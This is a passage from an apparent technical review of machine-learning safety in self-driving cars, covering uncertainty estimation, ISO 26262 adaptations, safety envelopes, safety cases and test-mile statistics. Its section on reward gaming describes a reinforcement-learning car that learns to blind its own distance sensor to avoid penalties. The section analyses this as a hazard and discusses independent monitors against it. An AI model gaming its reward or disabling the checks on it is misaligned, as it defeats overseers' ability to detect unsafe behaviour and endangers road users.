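Developers can also estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, by training several networks separately and comparing their outputs. McAllister and colleagues doubted that an ensemble's uncertainties could be combined meaningfully along a pipeline, or that they were of the right type for safety, but offered no experiment to support this. An ensemble of five networks needs five runs per image, compared with the 50 that Kendall and Gal used, although developers have to train and store all five networks. An ensemble also avoids dropout's approximation, but networks trained on the same images can all make the same error,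 like the three diagnostic models misled by a new scanner. If all five wrongly placed a white trailer 200 metres away, the epistemic part of the estimated uncertainty would be zero.

### Disputes about the two kinds

Kendall and Gal also claimed that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar examples, but in their own segmentation test the aleatoric estimate more than doubled on the indoor images, from 0.111 to 0.264. They found that a network modeling only aleatoric uncertainty and one modeling only epistemic uncertainty rank pixels by confidence in much the same order, and suggested that the kind being modeled compensates for the missing one. If so, the estimates separate noise in the data from the model's ignorance less cleanly than the definitions imply.

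Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, criticise the claim about unfamiliar examples as misleading and go on to question the whole division. The most widely used formula for classification, which Gal and other researchers popularised, measures uncertainty by entropy, a number that is largest when all answers are equally likely:

epistemic = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

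The last term is supposed to be the aleatoric part. If two runs each give a 50 percent chance that a shape is a pedestrian, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one run gives 99 percent and the other gives 1 percent, the average is still 50 percent and the total is still 1 bit, but the aleatoric part is 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is 0.92 bits.

According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, researchers read the aleatoric figure as the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, but with limited data it is only an estimate of that uncertainty and can be very inaccurate. The two runs that both gave 50 percent may have done so because the shape is ambiguous, or because the network has seen so few pedestrians in fog that it makes an even guess every time, in which case a few thousand foggy images would reduce its uncertainty. The formula gives the same result in both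 cases, so a developer who trusted it might decide that collecting more data was pointless.

They also object that researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for several different quantities, some based on variance, some on information and others on the density of the training examples. They argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover everything researchers want to describe, including the noise in the data, a model's accuracy, and how much its uncertainty would shrink with more data. They propose starting from the decision someone has to make and the loss that would follow from each outcome. The uncertainty is then the loss a person should expect, given current beliefs, from the best available action. With squared error this equals the variance, as in Kendall and Gal's formula, while other losses give other measures.

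For a car, the difference can be large. Suppose that overestimating the distance to an obstacle gives a loss of 10 units per metre and underestimating it gives a loss of 1, because a late stop is worse than an early one. If estimates of 40, 42 and 62 metres are equally likely, the best action is to assume 40, and the expected loss is 8. Estimates of 34, 54 and 56 metres have the same mean and variance, but the best action is to assume 34, and the expected loss is 14. The two sets are equally uncertain by variance, but the second is worse by a measure based on the decision, because one of its estimates is much shorter than the others. This measure comes closer than the Cambridge formula to Varshney's demand that the loss reflect harm, but it still depends on the model's beliefs being reasonable. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that the best action under a model's beliefs can turn out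 badly if those beliefs do not match reality.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, cites two studies from 2024 that question whether the kinds of uncertainty separate cleanly in very flexible models. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a proposal to replace the kinds with a spectrum. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, physicists and machine-learning researchers also disagree about what is uncertain. Machine-learning researchers usually know little about the process that produced their data, such as photographs of cats and dogs, so by epistemic uncertainty they mean uncertainty about the trained network's weights, which is narrower than Varshney's meaning.

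Researchers still divide uncertainty this way, including for models far larger than any in 2017. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies the entropy formula to language models and estimates the epistemic part with a recent approximation, the only variance-based method the researchers knew of that was practical at that scale.

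## The Waterloo analysis of ISO 26262

A good estimate of uncertainty can make a learned component safer, but it does not show whether the component complies with ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. In 2017 Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, searched the standard for rules that would have to change if software learned its behaviour from data. They found five problems, some in the hazard analysis and some in Part 6, which covers software development, and made a recommendation on each. In August 2018 Salay and Czarnecki published a longer report that assesses each requirement in Part 6 and rewrites those that do not fit machine learning. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answers.

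### Hazards without a malfunction

Under ISO 26262, something is a hazard only if a malfunction causes it. Salay and colleagues describe a driver who overestimates the car's intelligence and stops monitoring it while it steers. The standard already requires engineers to deal with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the Waterloo researchers think treating the problem as misuse is too simple, because automation also changes drivers who use it as instructed. People who seldom steer lose skill and may be less able to respond when they have to take over.

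In the crash near Williston, for example, the driver had stopped paying attention, and the regulator found no defect in the car.

This kind of hazard can also make the ASIL too low. If the automation erodes the driver's attention and skill, the engineers will have overrated how well the driver could still control the car, and the developers will apply less rigour than the risk requires.

Salay and colleagues recommend broadening the definition of a hazard to include harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle. The standard itself notes that a hazard could be defined more generally as a "potential source of harm". To find such hazards, they suggest using methods from research on driver assistance and on how people work with robots. Finding these hazards is harder than changing the definition. Engineers can list the consequences of a failed sensor before they build the car,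 but drivers adapt to a new system over months of use, as they did when better brakes led some of them to drive faster.

### Faults in training

The standard requires engineers to analyse how a fault in one part leads to a failure that may hurt someone. Some faults that seem specific to neural networks, such as a unit changing its connections at random while the car is driving, are caused by ordinary faults in the software that runs the network. Other faults do come from learning, such as a badly chosen network layout, a flawed learning algorithm or wrong labels in the training set. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard require tools designed to find these faults, and cite a technique for tracing misclassifications back to bad training data.

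They see nothing new in the failures themselves. A fault in training can only raise the component's error rate, so the failure is always a wrong output for some input, as in most software. They conclude that the standard's existing rules for analysing failures are enough.

This is not fully convincing, because an error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The first misses people at random in single video frames and usually finds them in the next frame, a fraction of a second later. The second misses all wheelchair users, who make up 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians in the test set. Only a car using the second detector is likely to hit someone.

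### Reward gaming as a fault

In reinforcement learning, a component learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible under a formula its developers wrote. Salay and colleagues took two hazards of this method from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A car might break traffic laws to arrive sooner, and a car penalized for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is. The second hazard is known as reward gaming. The researchers accept that such hazards may be unique to learned components, but say that the existing guidelines cover them because engineers can trace them to faults, in this case in the reward function.

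It is reasonable to call an incorrect reward function a fault. People wrote it, and their error makes the car violate a safety goal, such as always keeping a safe distance. If ISO 26262 covers design errors in programmed braking software, it should cover this error too.

But the label does not help engineers find the fault. In ordinary software, they find faults by comparing the program with its specification. For a component trained by reward, the reward function largely replaces the specification, and a car that blinds its own sensors satisfies it perfectly. The engineers would have to compare the reward function with the safety goal, and they are unlikely to notice the discrepancy unless they already know about the sensor's weakness.

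Reward gaming also undermines the ratings behind the ASIL. Engineers would naturally use ordinary driving to estimate how often a car is in a hazardous situation. Suppose a radar loses the vehicle ahead when the car is in a certain position in its lane, and human drivers are in that position for 1 second in every 1,000. A car that gains reward by not detecting nearby vehicles might spend half of each trip there, 500 times as long. A failure that the engineers rated as rare would then be routine. This is also hard to reconcile with the claim that training faults only raise an error rate.

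A monitor with its own sensor could catch the violation, because the learned component could not blind that sensor. ISO 26262 already lists external monitoring as a method for detecting errors, so the Waterloo researchers were right that the standard has a usable remedy. But engineers who did not expect reward gaming might connect the monitor to the same radar.

The 2018 report leaves out reinforcement learning. The closest it comes to the subject is a requirement, taken from Varshney, that developers check whether the loss function represents safety.

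### Whether anyone can specify a pedestrian

The standard assumes that engineers write a complete specification and check each step of development against it. The year after it came out, engineers from Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD argued that this is impossible for systems that interpret traffic. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, describe each level of specification as a set of functions

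f: I → O

from a system's inputs to its outputs. Assumptions about the world connect each level to the next. Designers of an airbag, for example, start from the goal that it must open in an accident. They assume that a certain acceleration in a certain direction means an accident, and write software that reacts to that acceleration. In a case decided by Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole caused the same acceleration, and the airbag opened and led to an accident. The software had met its specification, but the assumption behind the specification was wrong. Spanfelner and colleagues call such weaknesses functional insufficiencies, because the hazard arises although nothing is broken.

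Airbag designers can examine their assumption in advance, but developers of object recognition cannot. Nobody can describe every object, so they have only samples, and the rule that connects the samples to the safety goal does not exist until an algorithm has fitted it. This leaves a gap in the V model. Tests can show that the learning algorithm works as designed and that each unit of a network computes its formula, but not that the network can tell a car from something else. By the usual criterion, a component is correct if it handles all its samples correctly, even if it violates the safety goal on every other input.

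Spanfelner and colleagues argued against leaving these weaknesses outside the standard. Airbags and stability control also depend on imperfect assumptions, and excluding all such systems would make the standard largely useless. They proposed treating insufficiencies as the standard treats random hardware failures, by measuring their rate and accepting a small one. In one of their examples, an emergency brake's radar may mistake a drinks can for a car. If a can lies in a critical position once in 10 million kilometres and the radar mistakes it for a car 1 time in 100, cans would cause one needless emergency stop in a billion kilometres. The engineers could compare this rate with a limit set beforehand, and the manufacturer would monitor after the sale whether the estimate holds.

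Salay and colleagues applied the argument to pedestrians. They cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. This evidence supports two claims. The first is that the category has vague edges. Czarnecki's slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, include the example of a person whom labellers might class as either a pedestrian or a cyclist. Manufacturers can reduce this vagueness by agreeing on definitions and having several people label each image. Czarnecki mentions that as many as six independent votes may be needed. The second claim is that nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a person. This problem is the reason developers use machine learning at all, and agreeing on definitions does not solve it.

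### Partial specifications

Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard treat functions differently depending on whether developers can specify them completely. If they can, the standard could require them to program the function. If they cannot, they may use a learned component, but should write down whatever they do know about the right answers. For example, a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, so the car can discard any taller "pedestrian" as a false alarm.

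Salay and Czarnecki developed this into a theory of partial specifications, with a limit of 8 feet instead of 9. A partial specification restricts the answers without always determining them. For a detector F that answers yes or no to an image I, it can contain

- a necessary condition: if F(I) = yes, the object is less than 8 feet tall;
- a sufficient condition: if the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, and is standing, then F(I) = yes;
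- an invariant, meaning a change g to the image that must not change the answer: F(g(I)) = F(I).

The detector should give the same answer when the picture shifts by one pixel or when snow is added, and both requirements are invariants. Invariants are especially practical because developers can test them without labels. They could run 10,000 unlabelled street scenes through the detector, add artificial snow, run them again and investigate every answer that changed. Salay and Czarnecki also proposed using partial specifications to produce training data, choose the type of model, constrain training, verify the trained model and check its answers on the road.

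The height rule removes false alarms but cannot find a pedestrian the detector has missed, which is the more dangerous error. It can also cause misses, because a car with a single camera has to calculate an object's height from its size in the image and its estimated distance. If the car overestimates the distance by 50 percent, it calculates that a 6-foot person is 9 feet tall, and the rule deletes a correct detection.

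The sufficient condition addresses missed pedestrians, but mainly those that are easy to recognize. Salay and Czarnecki note that it leaves out a person who sits in a wheelchair, has lost an arm or is partly hidden. It also describes a pedestrian in terms of legs, arms and heads, which are just as hard to define in pixels. They suggest replacing the list of words with a flexible model of the body's parts. Developers train such a model partly from examples, so the specification becomes partly learned.

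### Redundant recognisers

When the ASIL is high, Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone can make the error rate acceptable. They recommend that the standard require fault tolerance, such as running two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets and treating any disagreement as a sign that one may have failed.

Suppose each recogniser misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But some pedestrians are hard for any recogniser, such as a person in dark clothes at night. Let p be the miss rate of each recogniser and s the share of its misses that the other has in common. The joint miss rate is approximately

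s × p + [(1 − s) × p]²

| Share of misses in common | Pedestrians missed by both |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 percent | 1 in 2,000 |

If the recognisers share a tenth of their misses, the pair misses 100 times as often as it would if their misses were independent. It still misses only a tenth as often as one recogniser, so the advice is sound, but engineers cannot multiply the two miss rates to get the pair's rate. A third recogniser would not help much if it tended to miss the same cases.

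With a moderate amount of testing, developers can check whether two recognisers tend to miss the same pedestrians. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in a thousand. In a test on 30,000 labelled pedestrians, two independent recognisers would have about a 3 percent chance of both missing the same person. If they shared a tenth of their misses, they would both miss about three people. The test must include enough difficult scenes, however. Proving that a pair is good enough is much harder. Czarnecki gives a sample requirement that a car detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres and miss at most one in a billion. To show this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need to test the car on about 3 billion pedestrians without a miss.

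Using different models and training sets also does little to protect against a weakness in a camera that the models share. The 2018 report gives an example with even less diversity, in which developers train several types of model on the same data and combine their outputs by voting. Wrong labels in that data would affect every model.

Designers must also decide what the car does when the recognisers disagree. Braking whenever either reports a pedestrian gives the low joint miss rate, but also the false alarms of both. Suppose each recogniser mistakes 1 object in 1,000 for a person and a city street has 500 signs, bins and poles per kilometre. The car would then brake unnecessarily about once per kilometre. Real systems could reduce this unnecessary braking by waiting for a second or third frame, but they would react later.

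### Safety envelopes

The Waterloo researchers also suggest that developers restrict the learned component to a safety envelope, a set of behaviours known to be safe. For example, a car must always be able to stop within the road known to be clear. With Czarnecki's range of 10 metres and maximum delay of half a second, and braking at 7 metres per second squared, this rule limits the car to about 32 kilometres per hour. Ordinary code can enforce that limit regardless of the neural network's output.

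Salay and Czarnecki extend the idea to perception. They propose a "decision gate" at which developers must ask whether a safety requirement needs machine learning. Nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they think engineers could specify and program "detect obstacles within 10 metres" with a suitable combination of sensors. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the second requirement is enough if the car only has to avoid hitting anyone. The car would need to recognise a person only if it could not avoid hitting one of two obstacles. A learned recogniser could run alongside the programmed one and improve the driving, for instance by predicting that a person may move unexpectedly, but safety would not depend on it.

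This is the most useful of the Waterloo proposals, since it moves the safety argument to software that engineers know how to check. But the 2018 report goes too far in aiming for guaranteed safety with a "zero error rate". A programmed obstacle detector also makes errors, although engineers can examine the assumptions that cause them. Spanfelner and colleagues raised this problem with an emergency brake that did not depend on machine learning. Its radar could mistake a drinks can or a manhole cover for a car, and they add that a different sensor would not solve the problem in general.

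The risk of unnecessary stops also limits the envelope. Czarnecki's slides show a research car with a second path from sensors to driving that uses no machine learning and detects fixed obstacles by laser scanner. They also mention a "plastic bag" problem, presumably that such a detector would stop the car for a drifting bag as it would for a rock. A manufacturer that made the detector less sensitive to avoid these stops would lose some of its protection.

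Another pattern in the 2018 report uses the cautious rule, which treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian, only when the learned recogniser has low confidence. This causes far fewer needless stops, but it doesn't help when the recogniser is confident and wrong, the failure that worried both Varshney and Amodei et al.

### Learning the whole system

The fourth problem is how much of a car's software a single learned model replaces. The extreme case is end-to-end learning, as in Nvidia's steering network. Salay and colleagues see this as a deep challenge to the standard, which assumes that software consists of separate units that people can understand and test one at a time. Researchers may find parts of a trained network that seem to have separate jobs, but these parts come from training and may change arbitrarily if developers retrain the network on slightly different data. An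 engineer's analysis of the old network would then be of little use for the new one. In some cases an end-to-end system also needs exponentially more training data than one with a programmed architecture.

Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning. In their conclusion they are stricter and want the standard to allow machine learning only in individual components. This conflicts with McAllister and colleagues' advice to train all of a car's components jointly. The Cambridge group also proposed that each stage produce readable outputs, which would meet part of the Waterloo objection but would not make the network's inner structure stable.

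Limiting machine learning to individual components also requires limiting their size, because a developer could otherwise call the whole driving system one component. ISO 26262 restricts the size of software components for this reason, but there was no accepted way to measure the complexity of a learned component.

### The required techniques

Part 6 lists 75 software development techniques, by the 2017 count, of which 34 apply to single units of code. Salay and colleagues sorted these 34 into three groups:

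- Some apply to learned components without change, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. Testing with extreme values is one. Fault injection also works, since testers can break a network's connections or alter its weights at random and see what happens.
- Some need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, people go through the code step by step, which they cannot usefully do with millions of weights.
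- About 40 percent, or roughly 14 techniques, do not apply at all. The rule against using a variable name for two purposes has no meaning for a trained model.

Many of the techniques that the standard highly recommends apply unchanged to machine learning, but most of these are highly recommended only at the lower ASILs. At the higher levels, where a missed pedestrian would matter most, fewer of the highly recommended techniques apply unchanged.

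Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard state the purpose of each technique instead of the technique. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make code clear so that people can find mistakes, so the standard could ask for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques. This would also help programmers who use less common kinds of programming language. But an assessor would need to know which techniques are accepted, and Salay and Czarnecki admitted a year later that the field had not yet agreed on most of its best practices.

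The 2018 report counts 83 methods in Part 6. The extra eight match the number of its coding guidelines, which the earlier paper may have left out. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how much of the standard's checking survives in two situations. Verification here means checking the design and code against the specification, while testing means running the software. They gave each method a weight R of 1 if the standard recommends it at a given ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it, and calculated

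score = (sum of R over the methods that still work) / (sum of R over all methods)

They then averaged the scores over the four ASILs.

| | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model, no specification | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Lacking a specification thus removes about half of both the verification and the testing, while an unreadable model removes three quarters of the verification and almost none of the testing. The table omits the case that matters most for self-driving cars, a deep network that recognises pedestrians, which has neither a full specification nor a readable structure. Such a network's score in each column can be no higher than the lower of the two figures, so at most about a quarter of the verification and half of the testing would remain.

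### The rewritten requirements

Czarnecki sums up the 2018 report as adapting 35 methods and adding 12 specific to machine learning. Several of the new requirements turn Varshney's ideas into rules that an assessor could check. Developers must choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case. They must also analyse and quantify aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in their data. The data must cover the range of possible inputs and represent high-risk situations more heavily, so that the error rate is lowest where errors do most harm.

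The rule on features is harder to defend. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to show that every feature a model uses is causally related to its output, but a deep network creates its own features from pixels, so there is no list to check. They suggest using explanation tools such as LIME. Czarnecki's slides include a case in which LIME showed that a tree had helped a network recognise a car, so the network broke the rule even though its answer was right. Nastl and Hardt later found that models restricted to causal features were less accurate, even on new populations, which is another reason to be careful with such a requirement. The rule would still be useful for finding shortcuts, which is the purpose of a related requirement that developers check whether the model passed each test for the right reason.

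Some existing rules become much more demanding. The standard requires unit tests to show that software meets its specification, and Salay and Czarnecki read this to mean that every test-set failure is serious and needs careful assessment, at all ASILs. Programmers can fix every known bug, but learned models usually have a test error rate above zero. With a 1 percent error rate on 100,000 test images, developers would have 1,000 failures to assess. The standard accepts a very low failure rate for hardware because nobody can eliminate random breakdowns. Salay and Czarnecki also say that a component's maximum error rate should depend on its ASIL and safety requirements, but they give no figures. Spanfelner and colleagues had wanted suppliers and manufacturers to agree on such limits. ISO/PAS 8800, a later specification for AI in road vehicles, addresses the same area.

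### Swedish engineers' responses

Henriksson, Borg and Englund, working in Sweden, took the Waterloo list to two functional safety experts for *Automotive safety and machine learning* (2018), asking for written comments and then interviewing them for 48 and 30 minutes. They found that the standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 unit-level techniques at ASIL D, and that by the Waterloo assessment seven of these need adapting. The study is very small, but its three suggestions go further than the Waterloo paper on some points. The researchers suggested that manufacturers set requirements for the training process and the network's design instead of trying to interpret the connections in the finished network. They also suggested measuring how much the network's output changes when its input changes slightly, and designing tests that detect when a model is uncertain or receives inputs unlike its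 training data.

Programmers normally use branch coverage to measure how many of a program's alternative paths their tests have run. The experts said that current tools already handle this, yet Henriksson and colleagues also call full branch coverage irrelevant to a neural network. Both can be true if the tools measure the code that runs the network. That code goes through much the same steps for every image, so testing it with a single photograph might cover nearly all of it and show almost nothing about whether the network recognises people.

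Henriksson and colleagues also treat coding rules, such as always giving a variable a starting value, as relevant to units that include learned components, whereas Salay and Czarnecki had judged such rules a poor fit. The difference again depends on whether a "unit" means only the trained weights or also the ordinary program that uses them, and an assessor would have to settle this before applying either list.

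A larger Swedish project, whose members included Volvo's truck and car companies, held monthly workshops with automotive experts, reviewed the research literature and surveyed people who work on safety-critical systems. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports that the workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). The team had planned to sort the literature using categories from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the challenges and from Varshney for the solutions. Neither scheme covered the papers they had collected, so they devised their own seven categories of challenges and five of solutions. They recommended that carmakers learn from aerospace, test whole systems in simulation, and put neural networks inside "safety cages", which are similar to the Waterloo envelope.

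## A safety case for learned object detection

Salay and Czarnecki tried to repair ISO 26262 one requirement at a time. In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann kept the standard for the faults it already covers, such as broken hardware, and proposed that manufacturers argue from "first principles" that the car is safe in other respects. Developers make a claim about the car's safety, break it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. The result is a safety case, also called an assurance case. ISO 26262 requires one too, but much of its argument consists of showing that the developers used the recommended methods, many of which do not fit neural networks.

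The proposal concerns cars that drive without a person's hands on the wheel. A driver-assistance system can switch itself off when a part fails, but a car without an attentive driver has to keep working. It also has to cope with surroundings that nobody can fully define at design time, which the three engineers call an open context. A separate standard, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, but its drafters were concentrating on driver assistance.

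The difficulty of the safety argument depends on what the network does. Engineers can set a measurable target for a network that only finds pedestrians, but the natural target for an end-to-end network is "avoid collisions", which is much harder to test. A network that keeps learning after the sale, separately in each car, is the hardest case because it can drift away from what the tests covered. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann therefore chose an example that they expected manufacturers to reach first, a convolutional network trained before the car goes on sale. It applies the same small filters across a whole camera image to find objects so that the car can avoid hitting them.

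### The claim and its assumptions

The top claim, labelled G1, is that the risk left over from functional insufficiencies in the object detector is acceptable. Separate arguments have to deal with hardware faults and show how much of the car's total risk the detector may contribute. The word "acceptable" gets its content from measurable requirements. The detector might have to

- locate a person from a distance of X₁ metres;
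- place the person sideways to within X₂ metres;
- miss at most a share X₃ of the people present;
- raise false alarms at a rate of at most X₄.

The engineers give no values but note that the figures can depend on the car's speed. If a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second, X₁ has to be at least 21 metres at 50 kilometres per hour and 69 metres at 100. The figures also depend on the rest of the car. If a radar caught half the people the camera missed, X₃ could be twice as large.

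The top claim rests on three assumptions. The first describes the environment, including which objects occur in it and how often. The second concerns the inputs, for example that the camera's resolution is high enough to detect a person 100 metres away. The third is that the chosen type of network could meet the requirements, given the right training.

Engineers can check the first assumption by counting traffic, although the counts go out of date. They can check the second with geometry. If each pixel covers 0.03 degrees, a small child's leg 8 centimetres wide covers three pixels at 50 metres and one and a half at 100. The third is harder to check, because when a trained network falls short, engineers don't know at first whether the cause is the network type, the data or the training.

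Together, the requirements and assumptions form a contract of the kind that Amodei and colleagues had borrowed from software design. Its condition is weaker than requiring identical training and test distributions, because an assumption about which objects occur and how often does not specify the exact pixels. But the condition still describes a distribution that may change.

### Five causes of insufficiency

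Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann support the top claim by arguing that developers have dealt with each cause of insufficiency in turn. For the causes, they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Varshney's paper of January 2016 and a 2015 paper on the hidden maintenance costs of machine-learning systems, all in one sentence. The first two groups had not cited each other, and here their work serves the same purpose. The three engineers turn the causes into sub-goals:

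| Sub-goal | What developers must show | Example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | The environment is well defined and the training data reflect it | Some critical situations are too dangerous to record |
| G3 | The detector is robust against distributional shift | Vehicles and clothing change over the years |
| G4 | It behaves uniformly across critical classes of situation | A slight change to an image reverses the answer |
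| G5 | It tolerates differences between the training computers and the car | The car's image filter differs from the one used in training |
| G6 | It tolerates changes to the rest of the system | A new model has its camera mounted higher |

The engineers cite *Concrete Problems* as the source of G3. They consider shift inevitable for a car in an open context, partly because the cars themselves cause it. Human drivers will change their behaviour once automated cars are common, and pedestrians might too, for instance by stepping into the road more often if they learn that the cars always stop. G3 covers only the first of Amodei and colleagues' two aims, good performance under shift. The second, recognising failure, appears in the evidence as monitoring while the car is driving.

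G4 deals with adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The engineers were unsure how often such images would occur naturally, but they took them as a sign that a network can give the wrong features too much weight.

G5 and G6 concern the company's own engineering more than the outside world. A network may come to depend on a quirk of the training computers' image processing, or on a particular lens, and nobody may notice until someone changes it. For updates, the engineers add a strict rule that a new version must safely handle every situation that the old one did. If an old detector missed 100 of 100,000 test pedestrians and a new one misses 60, the new one still fails the rule if the old one found any of those 60. Taken literally, this would keep a better detector off the road. The rule makes more sense for situations that the original safety case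 relied on, because a new failure in one of them would remove part of the evidence for that case.

The argument is only as complete as its list of causes, and the paper gives no reason to think that five are enough. For instance, it does not name wrong labels, which Salay and colleagues had counted among training faults. An assessor could ask for wrong labels to be added under G2, but the list could still omit causes that nobody has thought of.

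### Five kinds of evidence

The engineers expected that no single kind of evidence would be enough, so they listed several that developers could combine. One is the coverage of the training data. Developers can count images, check that they include known critical situations, and group the rest into classes within which the detector should behave similarly. Five kinds of light, six of weather, ten of road, twenty of person and five degrees of concealment give 30,000 classes, and 100 images of each would make 3 million. Another factor with ten values would raise that to 30 million. Developers therefore have to decide which combinations matter, and they may leave out dangerous ones.

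A second kind, saliency maps, replaces the reading of code. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer, so a person can check whether the answer depended on the pedestrian or on the kerb beside her. A third is an estimate of the network's uncertainty, for which the engineers cite Kendall and Gal. A fourth is black-box testing, including tests on computer-generated images. These images can show situations too dangerous to stage, but the safety case must then also assume that the results carry over to real streets.

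The last kind of measure operates while the car is driving. An object detected in one video frame should still appear in the next, and a radar or laser scanner should usually detect it too. The engineers say that such checks help against errors that appear in single frames. Comparing frames helps less when the detector misses a person in every frame, so those cases depend on the other sensors.

The car can also check the developers' assumptions by comparing the objects it detects with those they expected. This is the closest the proposal comes to recognising unfamiliar conditions, but the detector itself supplies the counts. Suppose the developers assumed four cyclists per kilometre, and the car enters a city with eight, where an unfamiliar style of bicycle makes the detector miss half of them. The detector counts four per kilometre, so the check detects no problem. Counts from a second sensor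 would avoid this if that sensor can tell cyclists from other objects.

### Why test drives cannot settle the matter

A manufacturer might hope to skip all this and drive the car until its record speaks for itself. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far it would have to go. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If a car has a fatality rate F per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

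(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than F, a manufacturer has to drive far enough that a car with rate F would have had only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / F = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 without a death. This record is almost no evidence about the cars' fatality rate, because even if they had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have had an 87 percent chance of covering that distance without a death.

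The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum that assumes no deaths during the test. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. A safer car would need even more miles for the same precision because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles in police reports, so a manufacturer could show that its cars match that rate with just under 4 million miles free of injuries.

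Car companies sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for components, and at that level the minimum falls to 64 million miles. But then a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test half the time.

This arithmetic also assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change during the test. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini agreed with RAND's conclusion and pointed out this assumption in a mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Manufacturers of learned components constantly violate this assumption. A company that retrains its detector every few months cannot simply add the old version's miles to the new version's. A rule that updates must never do worse, like the one in G6, would be one way to justify adding them.

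Koopman and Wagner (2016) had independently reached a similar view in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. Koopman noted in a thread titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that they had finished the paper before RAND's report became public. They proposed three remedies. Manufacturers could release cars in simple conditions first and add harder ones in stages. They could pair a complex driving component with a simpler monitor, much like the Waterloo envelope, so that existing methods for safe software need only cover the monitor. And they could inject faults deliberately instead of waiting for them. If a sensor fails dangerously once in a million miles, testers can cause that failure a hundred times in an afternoon, but only if they have thought of it.

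A safety case makes the amount of testing more manageable by separating how often a hazard occurs from how often the system fails to handle it. Suppose that someone steps into a car's path once in every 100,000 miles, and that the manufacturer wants missed pedestrians to cause at most 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The car has 1,000 such encounters in that distance, so it may fail in at most 1 in 10,000 of them. Proving this by ordinary driving would take about 3 billion miles. With staged, recorded or simulated encounters, it would take about 30,000 without a failure, which a company can do. The smaller test is enough only if real encounters are no more frequent than assumed and the test encounters are as hard as the real ones, and the safety case must defend both assumptions.

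### Confidence in the evidence

Burton and Gauerhof, both at Bosch, took up this second difficulty with a Bosch colleague and two researchers from the University of York, Ibrahim Habli and Richard Hawkins. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, argue that a safety case needs a further layer, which gives reasons for trusting the evidence. They mark six points in the argument where an assessor should demand such reasons:

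1. The assumptions about the environment and the neighbouring components are valid.
2. The performance required of the network is enough for the safety of the whole car.
3. The training process and the choice of model lead to a network that meets its requirements.
4. The training data are sufficient.
5. The test data are sufficient.
6. The results on the test data support the claim about performance.

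The paper concentrates on the last two. Let A be the assumptions, G the guarantee, s a sample of test inputs and E(s) the score on that sample. The evidence is worth something only if

E(s) > measurement target ⇒ P(G holds, given A) > required performance

The accuracy a detector must show in testing is higher than the accuracy it must have in use. Suppose a detector must handle 99.9 percent of cases correctly, and developers test it on 10,000 images drawn at random from the conditions of use. A detector with exactly 99.9 percent accuracy would make ten errors on average, but it would often make fewer by luck. To be 95 percent confident that the detector meets the requirement, the developers can accept at most four errors, so it must score at least 99.96 percent on the test. If the images were not drawn at random, for example because they all came from one city, no test score would be enough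 by itself.

The required performance is still an average, so developers would need separate contracts for critical groups such as wheelchair users.

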